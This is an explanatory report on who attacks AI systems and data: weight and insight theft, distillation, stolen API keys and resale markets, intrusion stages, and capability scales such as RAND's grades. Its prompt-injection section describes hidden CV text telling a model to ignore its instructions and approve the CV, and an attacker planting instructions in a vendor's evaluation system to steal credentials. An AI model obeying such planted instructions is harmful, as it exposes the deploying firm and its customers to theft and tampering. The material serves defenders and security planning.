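# Who attacks AI systems and data, and how their growing skill is changing corporate security

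## What do attackers want from an organisation's AI systems and data?

AI security is the part of computer security that protects AI models and the data, accounts and software around them from threat actors, which are people, groups or states that deliberately attack computer systems or data, or try to. The harm they do is theft, tampering or disruption. Theft means copying something out, such as a customer database. Tampering means changing data or systems so that nobody can rely on the records or on a model's answers. Disruption means making data or systems unavailable to the people who need them.

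What an attacker can get depends on the victim. Frontier developers train the most capable models and hold the models themselves. AI vendors sell access to their own or other companies' models, along with related tools. Most organisations only rent a model and connect it to their own data.

The example here is an invented but ordinary firm, an online retailer with a few hundred staff that has never trained a model. It runs a customer-support agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up their record, sends the message and the record to a vendor's model over the internet, and emails back a reply. The retailer pays by use, and its software identifies itself to the vendor with an API key, a secret string that works much like a password.

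### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, said developers should protect weights first because they contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might work out from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones these figures describe, but the weights are worth stealing because running a stolen copy costs so much less than training a model. The thief can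 also use the model without the developer refusing requests, monitoring use or closing the account.

Theft is the main worry with model weights, but tampering matters too. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of stolen or altered weights.

The size of model weights helps defenders. RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes a copy easier to notice while it is being taken out. Few people need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that lets staff and customers run the model without being able to copy the weights. Developers can't simply take the model offline, because paying customers want it available at all hours. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently; the press reports it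 cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The retailer has no model weights to lose, because the vendor keeps them. If the retailer ran an openly published model on its own machines, an attacker would gain nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download, but could still do damage by altering them.

An attacker can also copy some of a model's ability without accessing the file. In distillation, a trainer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. Developers use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. Illicit distillation is doing this covertly to someone else's model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers it as one of seven kinds of misuse.

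### Algorithmic insights

Attackers may also want the knowledge needed to produce a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way of cleaning training data or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. Frontier developers hold most of the valuable insights. The paper cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A competitor short of chips could partly compensate by stealing such techniques.

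Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each generation of models. To benefit from a stolen insight, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, as others discover the same thing.

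Insights are much harder to secure, and the harm from attacks on them is nearly always theft. They sit in code on laptops, design documents, management slides and researchers' heads, and an insight's size is no guide to its value. A panel of 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it is plausible for an idea that fits in a few lines. Outsiders can even infer some insights from how a product behaves.

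### Training data and customer data

A frontier developer's training data is a less important target for theft than one might expect. RAND noted that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they do not have exclusive control of it. But an attacker who poisons the data can make the resulting model misbehave.

Criminals who attack ordinary companies go for customer data. In the intrusions that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, opportunistic thieves typically went straight to the databases. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press the victim into paying. If the victim supplies software to other businesses, the thieves often use the stolen data to get into those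 businesses too. Anthropic sees only what attackers do with its own models, and it published the cases it found most notable, so they show what happens in such a theft but are weak evidence of how common it is.

Data also leaves the firm during ordinary work. The retailer's agent sends a customer record to the vendor with every question, and staff paste data into chatbots. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test of where such data goes. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that raised an alarm when used. Third parties visited the addresses and used decoy logins for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, poor data handling, and marketplaces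 for AI computing that gained unauthorised access to customers' prompts.

### API keys and the computing they pay for

A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an API key, or the token a browser stores to keep a user logged in. The computer checks only the credential, so anyone who presents a stolen one gets the owner's access.

AI keys are unusually useful credentials to steal. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell them in an established market, use them to run AI workloads at the victim's expense, and make the thief's activity look like the victim's. One hacktivist, a politically motivated attacker, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, used one company's key for about three weeks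 to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins, while the hacktivist scanned public containers, which are packaged programs that anyone can download, for exposed keys. Owners commonly expose keys by accident in public code, phone apps or websites, and attackers constantly search those places. Anthropic states that the thieves in these cases took the keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. It has an interest in saying so, but the methods it describes would not have required breaking into those systems.

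A stolen key leaves the retailer with a large bill and someone else's attacks logged under its name. If the vendor cancels the key, the support agent also stops working until the retailer installs a new one.

### Agents with access to mail, code and databases

Attackers want an AI agent's permissions. If the agent can read mail, change code or query a database, an attacker who steers it can do the same. Attackers steer agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do it.

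David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. He compares it with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent that attack by making the database treat whatever arrives in the form as data, never as a command. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create that boundary. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey whose findings are consistent with his view. It identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems, most of them fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws.

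When an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. Suppose an attacker posing as a customer sends the retailer a message with a hidden instruction to list other people's addresses. The attacker learns almost nothing if the agent can open only the sender's record, but may get the whole customer table if the agent can search it. An agent that can edit records or issue refunds also exposes the retailer to tampering.

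AI vendors are also targets, and they have more at stake. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in one vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the credentials it held, including working API keys from several AI providers. The attacker then used the same infrastructure to try similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

### How an intrusion runs

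Most thefts of data or keys follow a rough sequence of stages, though attackers skip some and return to earlier ones. The stages come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains, and CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, publishes short definitions of them. The October 2026 version in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 stages and 227 techniques for attacks on enterprise systems, and adds several techniques that involve AI.

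Attackers first want initial access, which is a foothold of any kind. They may trick an employee with a false email, exploit a weak spot in a public web server, or log in with a stolen credential, which is how most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began. They most prize zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. No patch exists when the attacker uses one, so even a firm that installs every update is exposed. Anthropic found that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely novel technique, though one did use a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites.

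The first account rarely gives access to anything valuable, so the attacker then looks around, collects more credentials, moves to other machines and seeks higher permissions. In one case Anthropic described, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Careful intruders also create their own keys so they can still get in after the victim changes the stolen password.

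Exfiltration, moving stolen data out of the victim's systems, usually comes near the end of an attack. According to MITRE, attackers often compress and encrypt the data first. They may send it in small pieces to stay under the size that triggers an alert, or through a popular web service that the victim's computers already use. After that, they can sell the data, demand money, or stay in the victim's systems to alter and destroy what is there.

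An arrangement much like the retailer's was attacked in this way in 2025. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, connected to its users' Salesforce customer records through OAuth tokens, credentials that let one online service act inside another. Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The tokens gave them the same access as the chat agent, so they did not need to trick it. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* how, from 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export records from one company after another. They counted each company's accounts, users and support cases, copied them in bulk, and searched the copies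 for passwords and cloud keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Working out the extent of the attack took longer than revoking the tokens, which Salesloft and Salesforce did on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had confirmed that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and they advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as compromised.

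### What each attacker could take from the retailer

The retailer looks different to each kind of attacker, quite apart from how skilled or well funded the attacker is.

| Attacker | What it could take | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Customer records, to sell or hold to ransom; the API key, to resell or to run further attacks | Theft, and disruption once the vendor cancels the key |
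| Rival AI developer | No weights, since the retailer has none; the API key, as a disguised way to distil the vendor's model | Theft, chiefly from the vendor |
| Employee or contractor | Whatever their own login opens: records, the key, the agent's instructions | Theft or tampering |
| Hacktivist | Records and internal mail to publish; control of the website | Theft and disruption |
| State | Records on particular people; a way into the retailer's customers and suppliers | Theft, as quietly as possible |

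The last row could apply even to a shop. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, which it links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that broke into at least three companies running guest WiFi for hotels. The attackers redirected guests' traffic and set up lures to put malware on their computers and phones. They were looking for people connected with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

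## Who are the attackers, and how is their capability measured?

Security teams usually sort threat actors by motive, because motive determines what an attacker targets and how long it makes sense to keep trying. Ability is hard to infer from motive, so analysts have also built scales to measure it.

### Motives, resources and patience

Hacktivists want to gain publicity or harm a political opponent, and they usually have little money. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report who used stolen API keys was a French speaker acting alone. This person tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. A victim can't end such a campaign by paying the attacker, because its purpose is to do harm.

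Opportunistic criminals want money and will take it from anyone, so they look for a weakness first and find out afterwards whose it is. One operator whom Anthropic tied to the ShinyHunters collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. A company gains a lot against such attackers just by not leaving credentials exposed.

Organised criminal groups can choose a victim and prepare. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that sells security services, describes a group known as Luna Moth that concentrated on American law firms. The group registered web addresses resembling the firms' own helpdesks, phoned employees while posing as IT support, and threatened to publish what it stole. Such groups can be loosely organised, though. The ShinyHunters affiliates seemed to have separate tools and habits, but Anthropic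 counted them as one operation because their aims and approach matched.

Commercial rivals want a model's abilities or the know-how behind it. Unlike most thieves, a rival developer already has the chips and engineers to use what it steals. It also has assets it could lose in court, which gives it a reason to prefer methods that look like ordinary use, mainly distillation.

Insiders already have access that an outsider might spend months trying to get. Their motives include grievance, money and loyalty to another employer or government, and they can wait for an opportunity while doing their normal jobs. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one.

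State-sponsored groups want intelligence, technology or the means to disrupt an adversary. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on such work. State-sponsored groups are the most patient attackers, and according to RAND, most of their intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

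An attacker's patience is hard to measure from outside. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses dwell-time figures from the security company Mandiant. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures depend on the defender as well as the attacker. A criminal may deliberately reveal an intrusion by sending a ransom demand on the third day, while a spy tries to stay hidden until caught.

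### Five grades of operational capacity

RAND's scale of operational capacity has five grades, OC1 to OC5, based on a combination of people, time, money and access. Each grade covers operations up to roughly the level shown in its row of the table.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempt | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
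| OC2: professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but sensitive access |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state institution | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
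| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same powers, with infrastructure and access built over decades |

The grade describes an operation rather than the group behind it, so a low-priority attack by a capable gang counts as OC2. RAND thought the top cyber powers could run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserved OC5 for the few operations they care about most. A company that learns a state is interested in it therefore still doesn't know which grade of attack to prepare for.

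Insiders don't fit neatly on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than ten professional hackers, but RAND put both in OC3 because defending well against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but it means OC3 doesn't describe a single level of skill.

The steps between grades are also uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum, and the round budget figures are better read as approximate than as precise.

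### How RAND estimated what each grade can do

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military seizure of a building. For most, the researchers found a real attack that had used the method. For a few, mainly AI-specific methods and advanced state techniques, they relied on experts who thought the method likely or testified that it already existed.

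RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers used a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. They overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

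A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The score applies to one operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Success means real progress towards stealing the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps.

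| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days at scale (a ready supply of them) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An amateur is estimated to have at most a 20% chance of finding and using a single zero-day. The estimate is 20% to 40% for a lone professional, 60% to 80% for a crime syndicate, and above 80% for both grades of state operation. Having a ready supply of zero-days is much harder, and the estimate falls to 20% to 40% for the syndicate and 60% to 80% for a standard state operation. A supply matters because the attacker can use another zero-day after the victim finds and patches the first.

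Even an attack with a low score can endanger a company if enough people try it. If each amateur attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The OC3 score also describes whichever member of that grade is best at the attack, so it doesn't mean that a disgruntled employee will probably find a zero-day.

Most break-ins don't need a zero-day. RAND gave amateurs a 3, or roughly even odds of success, for tricking staff, using exposed credentials, and exploiting flaws that already have a patch. An online retailer with no model weights faces the same three attacks, since they work just as well for reaching customer records.

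Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five grades in their study of algorithmic insights but changed the scoring. They asked 20 experts whether each attack vector was feasible, yes or no, and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 4 on that scale therefore seems to reflect how many experts said yes, whereas a 4 in the earlier work means a 60% to 80% chance. The newer panel judged software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. In 2024, the nearest equivalent, tampering with code that the victim builds into its own software, scored 1 for OC1. The threat may have grown, but the target and the scoring also changed, so we can't tell from these two results whether it did.

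### Scales that separate skill from resources

Security teams already had a scale for skill alone in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format in which organisations exchange reports about attackers. OASIS (2021), the standards body that maintains STIX, approved version 2.1 in June 2021. That version's sophistication scale has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. An attacker rated "none" is a complete novice, while one rated "strategic" can influence supply chains so that products reach buyers with weaknesses already in them.

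STIX records an attacker's resources in a separate field from sophistication. In version 2.0, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* explains that a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources, while a clumsy one may have those of an organised crime ring. RAND's single scale has no natural place for either. But STIX uses only words, without probabilities or budgets, to describe what an attacker at each level can do, so two analysts could easily disagree about where "advanced" ends and "expert" begins. Zhang similarly complains that the fields work as tags for sharing intelligence and weren't designed for graded analysis.

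Zhang's own proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes. It is meant for developers who test a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it and need to specify which attackers they are worried about. In April 2026 Zhang looked at twelve developers' published safety policies and found phrases such as "low-skilled actor" and "well-resourced state actors", mostly without definitions. Five of the twelve didn't describe a cyber attacker. The table gives both ends of each attribute's range, with Zhang's example of a five-person criminal group.

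| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Expands what anyone can do with one | Builds workflows around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts, can follow a procedure |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution with its own memory | A few people, informal leader |
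| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Own purpose-built systems |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week |

This separates the two kinds of attacker that RAND put together in OC3. A lone insider would usually score low on money and organisation, and a syndicate would score higher. The taxonomy counts access as infrastructure. It places an insider's position in the second of four tiers and a syndicate's own purpose-built systems in the third. That ordering may underrate the insider, because a login can be more useful to a thief than a set of servers. The taxonomy also records what attackers know before an AI model helps them, which a tester needs to work out how much the model adds.

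The drawback is that five attributes with five tiers and one with four allow 12,500 different profiles, more than any company can plan for. The tiers are also hard to apply. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate" fluency with AI but gives it the tier above Intermediate. The other worked example, a radicalised researcher who has barely gone beyond consumer chatbots, gets a tier that requires running one's own models. If Zhang's own examples don't quite match the definitions, other people's gradings probably won't match each other.

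The boundaries for money and time come partly from terrorism research, including a study of forty plots in Western Europe. Zhang treats these data as rough proxies and calls the top financial tier preliminary. That tier starts at $10 million, so it doesn't distinguish a $20 million operation from a $1 billion one. This hardly matters to a company worried about criminals, but it is a serious gap for a frontier developer worried about states. RAND's scale is the better tool for such a developer.

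### How far to trust the estimates

All three scales rest on judgement, and RAND's numbers look more precise mainly because RAND defined what they mean. Its experts agreed fairly well about attackers up to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5. Access to zero-days at scale was one of the vectors they disagreed about most, so the 4 and 5 at the end of that row are less certain than the 1s at the beginning.

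RAND argues that its scores may understate the threat, because the public sees only some attacks and the most advanced are the most likely to stay hidden. This is a fair point, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the scores are too low or too high. Some of the people involved also had a financial interest in the subject. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, which would have to pay for stricter security. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the report, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, which could gain from demand for it. These interests could bias the scores in opposite directions, but neither is a reason to discard the estimates, which remain the most detailed public ones of their type. They are good for ranking threats and deciding where to look first, but they can't support a calculation that depends on the difference between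 55% and 65%.

Attackers are also hard to classify because the classes overlap. Governments hire contractors and use criminals, and employees sell access to outsiders. PwC argues that financial crime, insider risk and fraud have merged into a single "threat ecosystem". That may be too strong, but PwC's cases do show different classes of attacker using the same approach. Luna Moth persuaded employees to give it access so it could extort their firms, and Russia-based groups persuaded people in government and defence to hand over login codes for their Microsoft accounts.

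Anthropic describes a group in Changsha, China, that is hard to classify. It scouted foreign government networks and collected military documents in line with state intelligence priorities, which looks like the work of a spy agency. But two of its operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group broke into systems by hand only inside China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't name a government sponsor. The operators could have been contractors, students building a portfolio, or both.

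### Attribution when skill is cheap

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and for whom. In STIX, an analyst can attribute a campaign to a threat actor and, separately, the threat actor to a real identity, and attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 (OASIS, 2025). Separating these links is useful because investigators often establish only some of them. Anthropic, for example, traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but couldn't confirm which customers had paid for them.

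An attacker's skill used to be one of the clues to who they were. If an intrusion needed custom malware and a team working for months, few groups other than states could have done it. The STIX Project's earlier *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab 1.0* described its top level of attacker as largely responsible for discovering zero-days. Anthropic now says that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. In the cases it describes, a hacktivist, a criminal crew and a Russian espionage operator all used AI agents to run campaigns against many victims, and each campaign would previously have needed a team.

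Other clues to who is behind an attack are also weakening. Several of the groups used PentAGI, an attack framework that anyone can download, so finding the same tool in two attacks is weaker evidence that the same group carried out both. The Russian operator's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, which makes new samples harder to match to old ones. The hacktivist rotated stolen API keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

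That leaves investigators with language, targets, mistakes and overlap with earlier investigations. Anthropic linked the Russian operator to Midnight Blizzard because one of the people involved spoke Russian, the targets centred on Ukraine, and public reporting on the group fitted what it saw. It calls its attribution "consistent with" that reporting, which is short of proof. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the Android apps carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the attacks. Anthropic could also watch these people use its model, whereas a victim has only the traces left on its own systems.

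Anthropic thinks intent now separates the classes of attackers better than skill does. This is probably true, but intent is much harder to use as evidence. A spy and a thief who log in with the same stolen password look identical at first, and the difference appears only when one demands money. Even a ransom note isn't conclusive, because a state can send one as a disguise.

There are two reasons to doubt Anthropic's stronger claim that criminals and states now have access to the same advanced capabilities. Its cases come only from people willing to use an American company's commercial model, which a state would presumably avoid for its most secret work. RAND's top grades also include resources that no model supplies, such as legal cover, the power to intercept communications and people to place in jobs. Placing a job candidate scored 1 for every grade below OC4, and better code doesn't change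 that score. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that skilled hacking alone is no longer a good reason to suspect a state.

RAND's definitions hold up fairly well when attackers use AI agents, because they grade an operation by comparing it with what a team of professionals could do. One person whose agents do what ten professionals could do in several months is running an OC3 operation, whatever that person's background. It no longer works to assign grades by type of attacker, such as OC1 for a hobbyist and OC3 for a syndicate.

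The scores for lone attackers are probably the most outdated. In 2024 RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks, but it didn't mark zero-days. Two years later, one automated workflow run by the Changsha group produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

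## How do criminals make money from AI systems and data?

Criminals make money from AI systems by stealing paid access to models, which they resell or use themselves, and data, which they sell or threaten to publish. They can steal both from many companies at once by breaking into a supplier. In October 2026, a wave of such break-ins hit companies that host AI models and software for others.

### Finding and testing keys

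Security companies call the theft of paid AI access LLMjacking, because the thief hijacks someone else's large language model (LLM) account. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the practice to May 2024. Malware News' *LLMjacking* reported at the time that Sysdig's researchers had found thieves who took cloud credentials from a server running vulnerable software and tried them on ten AI services.

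The search for credentials has since become highly automated. The ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps, according to Anthropic. Software unpacked each app, looked for credentials, tested them, and posted the working ones to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. A parallel operation supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. This person was collecting credentials of every kind, so a company could lose an AI key even if the thief wasn't specifically looking for one.

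Thieves also reach AI models through a company's cloud account. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) summarises cases that Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated. The thieves most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. In some cases they used an employee's cloud login to issue themselves new keys, which work without the extra code that a person must enter to log in. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, set up a web page inviting people to join a group of AI users and tricked them into pasting in the token that kept them logged in to their AI service.

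Criminals also steal credentials from infected laptops. Anthropic found criminals running websites that offered discounted access to several leading models. Visitors downloaded what looked like a popular AI tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the program sent the thieves every credential and login token on the machine. The program kept running, so when a victim noticed the theft and reset the account, it collected the new credentials too. Changing a key therefore does little good until someone has cleaned the laptop.

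Before selling or using a stolen key, thieves check that it works and what it can do. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, followed two corporate keys stolen from a supplier. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone sent a single request with each key as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The request was for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models. When that failed, it fell back to the less capable Opus 5.5, which responded.

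For the next few days, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that the keys still worked. Four days after the first test of one key, the thieves tried models from many developers and looked up the account's usage limits. They then made about 800,000 calls with that key in 30 hours, or more than seven a second, before it stopped working for them. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Opus models.

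The owner of that key had four days to catch the thieves while the losses were still small. But a few dozen extra calls a day are easy to miss. The online retailer's support agent might make thousands a day, so the extra calls would barely change its monthly bill.

### Who buys stolen access

The people who steal access often leave the reselling to others. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google found some groups now concentrate on breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. Anthropic describes a similar chain in which thieves sell keys and login tokens to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers use each key until it runs out and then switch to the next.

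Proxy resellers pass users' requests to an AI model through accounts the resellers control, often so that users can get around a ban. The customer usually sees only an ordinary-looking subscription. Some of the demand comes from rival developers, who can use these services for distillation. Other offers are aimed at anyone who wants cheap AI. Marc David's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys.

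Some sellers of AI access also steal from their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole the credentials for their real Anthropic accounts. The group sold these to other resellers, so it could earn money from the same customer twice. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people away from unofficial sellers, but the scheme is plausible because buyers have no easy way to check which model wrote an answer.

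Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, describes an earlier business of this kind. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The complaint alleges that the defendants systematically stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and then built two pieces of software. The first gave users a simple form for ordering pictures. The second sent each order to Microsoft's computers with a stolen key and returned the picture, so users needed neither a key of their own nor programming skill.

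The network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had three tiers, according to Information Security Buzz: creators who wrote the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the images. The complaint names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. It alleges that the network produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented, and that the tools helped users get around the content filters. These are Microsoft's allegations, and the company acknowledged that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys.

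The case suggests that price isn't the only reason people use stolen access. Someone who makes forbidden images on their own account risks a ban and leaves a billing record, while the trail from a stolen key leads to its owner. But three of the seven unidentified users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so they may just have wanted a free image generator.

### Goods, computing and cover

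A thief can sell a stolen key and keep using it, because a copy works as well as the original. One theft can therefore give the thief something to sell, free computing, and a way to disguise their activity as the owner's.

These benefits can conflict. Heavy use gives the thief more computing power but makes the theft obvious, and a key that several buyers use at once is likely to run out or attract attention sooner. The thieves whom Read and McCarthy watched gave themselves away by making 800,000 calls, and they lost the key within 30 hours.

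A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, kept a hacking campaign going for a month by spreading the work across stolen keys. The hacktivist used the keys to run AI agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. In one break-in, the agents copied about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including users' political opinions. The hacktivist was not trying to make money, but a criminal could also use stolen keys to save money on computing.

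Criminals who do want money have also switched to a victim's keys in the middle of an attack. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for three weeks, partly to continue attacking a non-profit they had already broken into. One of them also used it, at the company's expense, to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

### What the theft costs the victim

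Mandiant's cases in 2026 included fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access. These figures, from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), cover companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. They are the worst bills among cases serious enough for professional investigators, so a typical victim probably loses much less. After thieves broke into OpenCode, a coding tool, some of its users reported on social media that they had been billed hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Read and McCarthy.

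The bills Google reported were actual charges, while Sysdig's 2024 figure of more than $46,000 a day was an estimate of what an attack could cost if nobody stopped it, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the damage has grown.

Criminals have long stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but this usually raises the victim's bill gradually. AI charges can jump within hours because the provider will supply as much computing as the account's limits allow. This is presumably why the thieves in Read and McCarthy's case looked up the limits before they started. A company that checks its spending once a month will discover the theft far too late.

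The victim's loss is also a poor guide to the criminals' income, because a reseller that pays little or nothing for computing can profit while charging a small fraction of the normal price. At Jet Night's price, $100,000 would pay for about 1,700 monthly subscriptions. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published an estimate of what resellers earn, so the size of this market is unknown, even though some of the damage is well documented.

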